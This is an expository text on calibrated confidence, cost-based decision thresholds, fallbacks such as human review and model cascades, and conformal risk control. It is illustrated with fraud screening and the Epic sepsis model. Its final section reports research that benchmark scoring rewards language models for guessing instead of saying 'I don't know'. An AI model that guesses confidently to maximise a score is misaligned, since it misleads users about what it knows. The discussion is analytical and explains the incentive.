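A fraud score estimates whether a payment looks more like past frauds or past genuine payments, but not whether it looks like either. A screener built for dollars may treat a payment of 5,000 yen (roughly $30) as a $5,000 purchase and give it a high fraud score. A new kind of fraud that resembles ordinary shopping may get a very low score. Recalibrating on held-out data doesn't solve this, because that data contains no such cases either.

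Confidence scores can be less reliable in languages that are scarce in training data. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models on the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models were half as accurate in the African languages as in English, so a warning of likely errors would have been especially useful there. But their token probabilities were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of only 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English.

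Grimbly calculated what share of questions a model could answer in each African language, most confident first, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%. If the confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the models could have answered 51%. Recalibrating each language separately cut the expected calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but didn't raise the share of questions the models could safely answer, so a team that checked only calibration would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

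The difficulty of the questions may also be part of the explanation. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUC fell to 0.54, so confidence ranks answers poorly when questions are hard, even in English. Most of the gap remained when Grimbly compared questions that were equally hard in English, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so the study can't separate the effect of language from that of difficulty. Whatever the cause, anyone deciding whether to deploy the system has the same problem, because the score is least useful where the model makes the most mistakes.

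Other ways of measuring confidence have the same problem. Stated percentages were even worse calibrated than token probabilities in the African languages, and taking 40 samples instead of 10 raised the AUC by at most 0.024 in the three models Grimbly tried. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured a score that combined repeated answers with stated confidence. Its ECE was about 0.18 on benchmarks similar to the training data and 0.31 on different ones. A new training method reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18, but the error was still nearly twice as large on the different benchmarks.

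Models do report low confidence on some questions they can't answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, one question asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On questions like this, the better models usually stated a confidence of about 25%, the correct figure for a blind guess among four options, and were right more often than that. But such questions are easy to recognise as unanswerable from their wording, whereas the yen payment looks like any other payment unless something checks the currency.

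Out-of-scope detection separately checks whether an input is the kind the system was built to handle. The simplest version uses rules, such as rejecting any currency except dollars and euros. Software that identifies languages could also pick out questions in Wolof, for example, before anyone relies on the model's confidence in its answers. When no rule is adequate, a detector can measure how far an input is from the training examples, often by comparing the model's internal activity, and flag unusually distant ones. The system can then use its fallback even if the confidence score is high.

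A distance-based detector needs its own threshold and raises false alarms. If it flags 1% of the 100,000 daily payments and each manual check costs $4, the checks cost $4,000 a day. It will also miss fraud that closely imitates ordinary shopping. Testers should try it on kinds of unfamiliar input that its developers didn't use to build it, since a detector tuned to catch foreign currencies may still fail to flag a payment whose card history is missing.

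## Setting a decision threshold from the costs of each error

When a model's scores are calibrated, the best decision threshold can be calculated from the cost of each kind of error. In the running example, missing a fraudulent payment costs $200, wrongly blocking a legitimate one costs $10, and correct decisions cost nothing. The best threshold is about 4.8%, far below the 50% that common machine-learning software uses by default.

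### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so blocking costs (1 − p) × $10 on average. Approving it is a mistake with probability p, so approving costs p × $200 on average. If C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

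p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

With the costs in the example, the threshold is 10/210, or 4.8%.

If a payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and blocking it costs $9 on average while approving it costs $20, the system should block it, even though nine out of ten such payments are genuine. A 50% threshold is right only if the two errors cost the same, and an 80% threshold only if turning away an honest customer costs four times as much as missing a fraud.

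The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated score already reflects it.

### Costs that grow with the payment

Suppose a missed fraud costs the payment amount plus $20 for investigation and customer service, rather than a flat $200. The threshold is still 4.8% for a $180 payment, but it rises to 32% for a $1 payment and falls to 0.2% for a $5,000 payment.

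Both extremes look wrong. A threshold of 0.2% for a $5,000 payment equals the base rate, so the system would block even a payment of average risk. The mistake is to let the cost of missed fraud grow with the payment while keeping the cost of blocking a genuine customer fixed. Blocking a genuine customer also loses the company its commission, and if that is 2%, the threshold for a $5,000 payment rises to about 2.1%. For a $1 payment, a threshold of 32% would approve many test payments on stolen cards, even though missing one costs far more than $1. If a successful test leads to another $180 of fraud on average, the threshold drops to just under 5%.

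Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a programming tutorial, tries this on the widely used set of 284,807 card payments. It assumes a 2% commission, a €10 cost for refusing a genuine payment, and a loss of the full amount plus €20 for each missed fraud. The threshold ranges from about 33% for the smallest payments to 2% for the largest. Half of the data served as a test set, with these results:

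| Policy | Profit on the test set |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | €216,525 |
| Threshold of 50% | €235,235 |
| Separate threshold for each payment | €237,032 |
| Single threshold of 3%, found by trying many values | €238,123 |
| Separate thresholds, after recalibrating the scores | €238,588 |
| Perfect knowledge of which payments are fraudulent | €251,032 |

Most of the gain came from using a model at all, and a better threshold added at most about €3,400. The separate thresholds beat the single one only after recalibration. This makes sense because the formula assumes that scores are true probabilities, whereas a search keeps whichever threshold earned the most. But the test set contained only 246 frauds, so one or two large ones could account for the €465 difference between the two best policies. The tutorial recommends confirming the result on more data.

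### Measuring every outcome from the same baseline

Correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general formula, where C_TN and C_TP are the costs of a true negative and a true positive:

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) ÷ (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

A benefit counts as a negative cost. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a genuine one costs $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns it 2% of the amount. For a $100 payment, the threshold for refusal is a fraud probability of 22/142, or about 15%.

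The formula works only if each error costs more than the correct decision in the same case. If blocking cost less than approving for genuine payments as well as fraudulent ones, the best policy would be to block every payment regardless of its score.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, and takes as an example the cost table that came with a well-known set of German loan applications:

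| | The applicant would default | The applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| **The bank refuses the loan** | 0 | 1 |
| **The bank grants the loan** | 5 | 0 |

The 5 is money the bank loses, and the 1 is profit it could have made. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether the applicant was good or bad, so the two entries in the top row should be equal. Suppose the bank has one applicant in each of the table's four cells. It loses 5 on one and earns 1 on another, a net loss of 4. If it instead lends to four good customers, it earns 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but their total costs in the table are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

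The corrected table has zeros in the top row, a cost of 5 for a loan that defaults and a cost of −1 for a loan that is repaid. Both tables give the same threshold: the bank should refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six (17%) chance of defaulting. However, the faulty table gives wrong results when used to forecast profits or to compare groups of applicants with different default rates. If an analyst makes the similar mistake of counting the lost profit of 1 both as a cost of refusing good applicants and as a gain from accepting them, the threshold rises from 17% to 29%, and the bank approves loans it should refuse. Elkan therefore recommends recording gains and losses relative to the bank's position before the decision, since that baseline is hard to get wrong.

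### When the base rate changes

A change in the base rate leaves the threshold alone but makes the scores wrong. Elkan proves a correction that uses odds, meaning p ÷ (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

If fraud rises from 0.2% of payments to 2%, the odds that each payment is fraudulent go up about tenfold. A payment that scored 1% now has a 9% chance of being fraudulent, so the system should block it instead of approving it.

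The correction matters even more when developers train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, which they often do because fraud is rare. If such a model gives a payment a score of 0.9, the real chance of fraud at a base rate of 0.2% is 1.8%, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so the system should approve the payment. Comparing the raw score with the threshold instead would block many honest customers.

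Developers can also account for the costs of each error by changing the training data. If they keep only one in twenty genuine payments, a program with a 50% threshold will behave as if its threshold were 4.8%. Elkan advises against this for the standard methods of the time because it changed the resulting models very little. Training on the original data and applying the threshold afterwards is simpler, and it lets the company change its costs without retraining the program.

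The correction works only when nothing but the base rate has changed, so it can't adjust the scores for a new kind of fraud.

### Net benefit and decision curves

A threshold also says how many false positives are worth accepting to catch one more true positive. Net benefit uses that exchange rate to put both on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

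Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. At 4.8%, t ÷ (1 − t) is 1/20, so twenty wrongly blocked payments cancel out the benefit of catching one fraud. Suppose that at this threshold the payment screener blocks 140 frauds and 600 genuine payments out of 100,000 payments a day. Its net benefit is (140 − 30)/100,000, or 0.0011, equivalent to catching 110 frauds with no false alarms. At $200 per fraud, that is worth $22,000 a day. Adding up the costs gives the same saving, since approving everything loses $40,000 a day, while the screener's 60 missed frauds and 600 wrongly blocked payments cost $18,000.

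The measure comes from medicine, where people find it hard to assign a value to outcomes but can often say how they would trade one against another. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10% and treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

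Doctors and patients disagree about such trade-offs, so a decision curve shows net benefit at every threshold that a reasonable person might hold. It compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one. In Vickers and colleagues' hypothetical example, 10% of the men have aggressive cancer. The model is the best choice except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where giving every man a biopsy is better. At a 10% threshold, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. The curve stops at 20% because the researchers thought it unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

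Unlike AUC, net benefit falls when scores are badly calibrated. If a fault divided every predicted risk by ten, the AUC would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4% and would probably decline the biopsy.

Developers should weigh the consequences of each type of error first and set the threshold from those. They should not choose the highest point on a decision curve, because each threshold weighs false positives differently. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that net benefit can identify the best model at a given threshold, but that comparing or averaging it across thresholds requires further assumptions.

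Researchers also disagree about whether to wait for stronger evidence before switching to the option that looks better. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if its lead isn't statistically significant, just as a commuter should take the bus route that has been faster on average. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, reply that replacing an established practice too early can impose unrecoverable costs, so a cautious organisation may want more data first. Vickers and colleagues' argument seems right for a payment threshold that the company can change back the next day, but less convincing for a hospital that would have to retrain its staff.

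### When staff can check only so many cases

Decisions are no longer independent of each other if, for example, the screener sends suspicious payments to staff who can check only 500 a day. When more than 500 are worth checking, the best the team can do is check the 500 with the highest scores, and the score of the 500th becomes the cut-off. The day's scores aren't available in advance, so the team would estimate the cut-off from recent days.

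A cut-off set this way reflects the number of staff, not the cost of errors. If the 501st payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, a $4 check that reliably caught fraud would save $20 on average, so hiring another checker would pay. On a quiet day, perhaps only 300 payments justify a check, and filling the quota would waste money on payments that are almost certainly genuine. The team should therefore keep a cost-based threshold as a minimum.

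Limited capacity also reduces a model's value. Singh, Shah and Vickers call the net benefit that remains when resources are limited "realized net benefit" in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*. A hospital that bought a model because of its ordinary net benefit could benefit less than it expected if it had no beds for the patients the model identified.

### Scoring a model over a plausible range of costs

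Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, restate the proof that choosing a model by accuracy is the same as minimising expected cost when both errors cost the same. They point out that weighting the errors equally is strange in prostate cancer screening, where one error can lead to a death and the other to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

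Researchers still use accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability) reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, AUC was the most common metric. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

The Brier score equals the expected cost averaged over every threshold from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. It therefore accounts for different error costs, but over too wide a range. For the payment screener, half the weight would go to thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if blocking an honest customer is worse than missing a fraud.

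Flores and colleagues therefore average over a plausible range only, from a to b:

bounded Brier score = [average of (y − clip(s))² − average of (y − clip(y))²] ÷ (b − a)

Here s is the score and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The clip function raises anything below a to a and lowers anything above b to b, so a difference between two scores doesn't count if both are below a or both are above b.

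They tested it on models that predict breast cancer, where doctors may prescribe the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk. Different guidelines and studies put the treatment threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the four models had been adjusted to work well near 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was the worst, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but its score between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% better than theirs. A hospital that relied on the ordinary score would therefore have rejected the most useful model. All four models were weak, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, so these results don't justify using any of them.

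The same approach shows how precise a cost estimate needs to be. If a missed fraud costs between $100 and $400 and a wrongly blocked payment between $5 and $20, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.2% to 16.7%. If one model is best throughout that range, the company can choose it without estimating the costs more precisely. If the best model depends on the threshold, it's worth paying for better estimates.

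### Costs that resist pricing

Some harms are hard to express in money, and people who suffer the same error may value it differently. Vickers and colleagues contrast a father of young children, who wants any dangerous cancer found early, with an older patient who would rather avoid an invasive procedure. Both preferences are reasonable, so a hospital that applies one threshold to both patients will serve at least one of them badly. It would do better to report the risk and let patient and doctor decide, though this wouldn't work for a bank screening payments, which can't ask each customer.

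An organisation can set a threshold without putting a price on each error by fixing the highest miss rate it will accept and then minimising false alarms. For the payment screener, the team would sort known frauds by score and choose the highest threshold that leaves no more than 20% of them below it, with some margin for chance. This makes sense where the law sets a limit, or where the people harmed by a miss don't share in the savings from fewer false alarms.

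But the limit still implies a cost for each missed fraud. Suppose the screener can meet the 20% limit only with a threshold of 2%. The company is then acting as if a missed fraud were 49 times as costly as a wrongly blocked payment, or $490 if a wrongly blocked payment costs $10. The company should calculate this figure and ask whether anyone would defend it.

A fixed miss rate also adapts poorly to changes in the fraud rate. If fraud became ten times rarer, the screener would still have to block about as many honest customers to catch a tenth as many frauds. With a cost-based threshold and scores corrected for the new fraud rate, it would block fewer honest payments and fewer fraudulent ones.

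### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, sells a model that regularly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had properly tested it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Kat Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63.

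These alerts were better than no alerts only if missing a case is at least seven times as bad as examining a patient unnecessarily, because there were about seven false alerts for each true one. Examining every patient would have found the other 1,709 cases, with about 17 unnecessary examinations for each. If a miss is more than 17 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, which is quite possible for a disease that kills, examining everyone would be better than using the model, provided the hospital had the staff. The alerts were therefore the best of the three policies only for decision thresholds between about 5% and 12%.

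Even this overstates the model's benefit, because doctors had already recognised most of the cases. Only 183 of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic replied that the researchers "picked a low threshold value" suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It said each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user. It also said the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed.

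Epic is right that different users need different thresholds, but no threshold can make up for a score that ranks patients poorly. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more than the two-thirds of cases already missed, and a lower one would have produced more alerts.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as sepsis, and a cost per missed case is meaningless until people agree on what a case is. Epic had told customers that its model could tell a patient with sepsis from one without it at least 76% of the time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened. One of the study's leaders, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's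 analysis wasn't wrong but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use.

Later tests showed that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients. When predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. When only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture were counted, the figure fell to 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors were already worried.

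The same cut-off also gave different results elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two emergency departments in Houston that used the threshold of 6. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of visits, compared with 18% of hospital stays in Michigan. The alerts caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases that began within six hours, and 7.6% of them were correct by that measure.

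Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss far more patients than it intended. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

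*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits and stays in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the scores before using a threshold from the cost formula. The model gave a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are given little weight.

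Dutta and colleagues also reported the cut-off that best balanced the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients not flagged. It was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Giving a percentage point of each share equal weight treats a missed case as 33 times as bad as a false alarm among all patients, because 2.9% of them had sepsis, but only nine times as bad among the emergency admissions, because 10% of them had it. It's hard to see why a missed case should matter less in the sicker group.

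None of these tests shows whether the alerts save lives. Epic has cited a study that associated its system with lower mortality from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study of the model that suggests better outcomes. That study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts. Greater awareness of sepsis might have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate by itself.

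### Putting the reasons in writing

A number such as 6 or 4.8% doesn't tell the next person what it was for. An organisation should record the reasons along with the threshold, and for the payment screener the record could look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who bears each cost | The company pays for missed fraud; shops lose sales when it blocks a genuine payment; customers bear the delay and embarrassment |
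| Where each figure comes from | $200 is last year's average loss per fraud, including later frauds on the same card; $10 assumes that 4% of wrongly blocked customers leave and that each was worth $250 |
| The range tried | $100 to $400 for a missed fraud and $5 to $20 for a blocked payment, giving thresholds from 1.2% to 16.7% |
| Legal or safety limits | The screener may miss no more than 20% of frauds, whatever the costs suggest |
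| The owner | The head of payment risk, who approves every change |
| What triggers a review | A new model version, a fraud rate outside 0.1% to 0.5%, a change of more than a quarter in either cost, or a year without a review |

The first row is easy to skip. Probabl's tutorial advises data scientists to agree on the costs with business stakeholders, which is sensible but leaves out the customers. The $10 covers only the profit the company loses when customers leave. Someone whose card fails at a petrol station late at night may suffer much more than that, and if they stay with the bank, the loss never appears in its accounts.

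As with a release criterion, the team should set a range for how much worse one error is than the other before it sees any results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but limited its conclusions in advance to those from 5% to 30%. Those limits treat a missed cancer as 19 times and 2.3 times as bad, respectively, as an unnecessary expert review of a sample, and a pathologist can challenge either number.

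A new model version should always trigger a review of the threshold, even if the costs of each error haven't changed. A hospital that moved to the second version of the sepsis model but kept its old alert threshold of 6 would be using a number chosen for a different score.

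## What a system should do when its confidence is low

A payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent costs $9 on average to block and $20 to approve, but a $4 check by a person would be cheaper than either. A system with a good fallback can therefore do better than a system that uses any single threshold.

### Six fallbacks

The main fallbacks differ in how long they take, who has to be available, and whether anyone can undo the result.

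| Fallback | Time | Staff | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain: a chatbot tells a customer that it doesn't know | Almost none | None at first, but the customer may phone instead | Usually, unless the customer misses a deadline |
| Ask: a bank requests a code from the cardholder | Seconds to minutes | None, but the cardholder must be reachable | Yes, because the payment hasn't gone through |
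| Use a simpler rule: approve unscored payments below $50 and decline the rest | Milliseconds | Someone to write and update the rule | Only as far as the payment itself |
| Pass the case to another model | Less than a second to minutes | None | Yes, until the other model's decision takes effect |
| Pass the case to a person | Minutes to days | Trained people on duty | Yes, if the case can wait |
| Stop safely: a robot arm halts | Seconds | Someone to restart it | Yes, if stopping leaves everything stable |

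None of these fallbacks is safe in every situation. Refusing a payment as a precaution can leave a traveller without a hotel room. A self-driving car that stops when it is unsure may stop in a motorway lane, where another vehicle can hit it. It also can't wait for a person to review the scene. A chatbot that declines to give the maximum dose of a drug avoids a wrong answer, but the person asking may still have to decide on a dose that night.

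For an agent, the right fallback also depends on what it has already done. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of fallbacks: reverting the agent's changes, telling the user that it is stuck, and handing the task to a different model. An agent that gives up halfway through reorganising a database may need to do all three, because otherwise whoever takes over would inherit a broken database.

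### Chow's rule and the three zones

The theory of when to use a fallback began with machines that read printed characters. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, trace it to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. Chow's reject option lets the machine leave an unclear character for a person. Suppose an error costs 1, a rejection costs d and a correct reading costs nothing. If the most likely character has probability p, accepting it costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should accept it when

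p > 1 − d

With d = 0.1, for example, the machine should accept only readings that are more than 90% likely to be right.

The payment screener's two errors have different costs, so each action needs its own line. If p is now the probability of fraud and a check is always right, the average costs are:

- approve: p × $200
- check: $4
- block: (1 − p) × $10

Approving is cheaper than checking when p is below 4/200, or 2%. Blocking is cheaper than checking when 1 − p is below 4/10, meaning p is above 60%. The screener should therefore approve below 2%, check between 2% and 60%, and block above 60%.

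| Probability of fraud | Approve | Check | Block | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.00 | $4.00 | $9.90 | Approve |
| 4.8% | $9.52 | $4.00 | $9.52 | Check |
| 30% | $60.00 | $4.00 | $7.00 | Check |
| 80% | $160.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | Block |

The old threshold of 4.8% now falls inside the checking zone. Blocking and approving cost the same at that threshold, so a check saves the most there, $5.52. If a check cost more than $9.52, it would never be worthwhile, and the screener would go back to a single threshold.

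When staff can't check every payment, which ones they should check first depends on whether the system can block payments by itself. If a check is the only way to stop a fraud, they should start with the highest scores. If the system can also block payments, they should start with the ones where a check saves the most money. Checking a payment with a 10% chance of fraud saves $5, but at 50% it saves only $1, because blocking the payment costs only slightly more than checking it.

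The zone is sensitive to the cost of a check. If some customers give up while they wait, and that raises the true cost to $6, the zone shrinks to between 3% and 40%. Mistakes by reviewers would narrow it further.

### Selective prediction

A chatbot that answers some questions and hands over the rest is doing selective prediction. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises both, and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

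Suppose a shop sorts 1,000 questions about refunds by its chatbot's confidence, highest first. Each wrong answer costs the shop $25, and handing a question to a person costs $4.

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among all answers | Error rate among the last 200 added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1% | 1% | $3,250 |
| 40% | 8 | 2% | 3% | $2,600 |
| 60% | 24 | 4% | 8% | $2,200 |
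| 80% | 64 | 8% | 20% | $2,400 |
| 100% | 150 | 15% | 43% | $3,750 |

Of the five options, 60% coverage is the cheapest. A manager who would accept an 8% error rate might choose 80% coverage, but 20% of the last 200 answers are wrong, and by Chow's rule the chatbot should hand over any question with more than a 16% (4/25) chance of a wrong answer.

The curve depends on how well the chatbot's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to whether the chatbot was right, the error rate on the questions it still answered would stay at 15% however many it handed over.

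A single threshold also works poorly for questions that have no right answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sorted a model's responses into right answers, wrong answers, and answers to unanswerable questions. Identifying the unanswerable questions required a different signal from the one that separated right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot may therefore need one check on the question, such as whether the product it mentions exists, and another on the answer.

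### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends people the cases on which the model is weakest, but people may be weak on those cases too. Learning to defer means training a system to estimate how likely the person is to be right on each case, as well as how likely the model is. The system hands over a case when

(person's chance of being right − model's chance of being right) × cost of an error > cost of the handover

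Suppose an error costs $50 and handing a payment to a reviewer costs $4. On one payment, the model has a 70% chance of being right, and a reviewer who sees the same data has a 72% chance. Handing it over reduces the cost of errors by $1 on average, which is less than the $4 handover cost. On another payment, the model has an 85% chance of being right, but the reviewer can phone the customer and has a 99% chance. Handing that one over reduces the cost of errors by $7 on average, which is more than the handover cost. A confidence threshold that handed over only one of the two would pick the first, where the model is less confident, even though only the second is worth handing over. If the reviewer were always right, this comparison would give the same answer as Chow's rule.

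Estimating reviewers' accuracy is difficult because the team needs records of what people decided in many kinds of case and what turned out to be true. Most companies have such records only for cases that an earlier system handed to people, so the estimates are least reliable for the cases that system decided alone. Sending people a small random sample of those cases would supply the missing records. The estimates also go out of date when experienced reviewers leave.

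### Cascades of models

Passing a doubtful case to a larger model is usually cheaper than passing it to a person. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per question and a large one costs 10 cents. If the small model handles 70% of questions alone, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents per question. This arrangement costs less than sending every question straight to the large model as long as the small one handles more than 10% alone.

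Fanconi and van der Schaar built a cascade that runs from a small model to a large model to a person. After the small model answers, either model can judge whether the answer is right. Using the large model as the judge still takes fairly little computation, because reading an answer takes much less than writing one. They calibrate these judgements on 100 labelled examples to estimate the probability that the answer is right and how uncertain that probability is. The large model answers instead if the probability is too low, and the question goes to a person if the uncertainty is too high.

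They set the thresholds by minimising

system risk = P(wrong answer given) + a × average computing cost + b × P(handover to a person)

The weight b, like d in Chow's rule, sets how bad a handover is relative to an error, so b = 0.2 makes a handover one-fifth as bad as an error. In most of the tests on science and medical questions, the cascade was more accurate than a single model and reduced costs.

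The cascade adjusts its thresholds during use, but it receives the true answer only when a person takes over, so it gets no feedback on confident mistakes. The formula for tuning the thresholds also has a problem. As printed, it replaces the first term with 1 minus the chance of a correct answer. This counts every handover as an error and then adds the penalty b, so the best setting would be never to hand anything to a person. A team that copies the method should use the original formula.

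### Conformal risk control

A risk-coverage curve describes the cases in a sample, and a team may want a guarantee about the next case. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The team chooses a loss, such as 1 for a missed fraud and 0 for a caught one, and a limit α on its average. It then makes the system gradually more cautious and stops at the first setting where

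(n ÷ (n + 1)) × average loss + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled cases and B is the largest possible loss. The formula in effect adds one imaginary case with the worst possible result.

Suppose the payment screener has 200 known frauds and a limit of 20%. The formula allows 39 misses, because (39 + 1)/201 is 19.9%, while 40 misses would give 20.4%. With only three known frauds, no setting would pass, because even zero misses would give (0 + 1)/4, or 25%.

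*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds only on average, over both the labelled data and the new case. Some samples of 200 frauds will give a threshold that is too lenient, and in this example the true miss rate would exceed 20% about 47% of the time. A team that wanted 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the 20% limit could accept only 30 misses in the sample. The guarantee also covers fraud as a whole, not each type of fraud. Small test payments make up 40 of the day's 200 frauds, so a screener could miss nearly all of them and stay within the limit.

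The method assumes that the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. This assumption fails when a new kind of fraud appears.

The loss must also never rise as the system becomes more cautious. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer meets this condition, since declining more questions can't increase it. The error rate among answered questions can rise, because the chatbot may decline questions it would have got right. A chatbot that answered only one question in ten could meet a 5% limit on wrong answers across all questions even if half the answers it gave users were wrong.

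If the loss can rise as the system becomes more cautious, *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. One remedy, in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), replaces each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system far too cautious. Losses of this kind are likely with agents, since stopping a task halfway may do more harm than finishing it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent's choice of actions and has to deal with such losses.

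### Why language models guess

Language models often answer when they should abstain, and part of the reason may be how developers grade them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so a model gets the best expected score by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

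They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam.

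OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show those results with the penalties applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

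o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts the other model ahead. With either penalty in the table, a model that answered no questions would score zero and beat both, although the two models might have abstained more if the questions had included the penalty.

The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but not how much of the guessing the tests cause. Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

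In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models of late 2025 answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A developer whose model is ranked by accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

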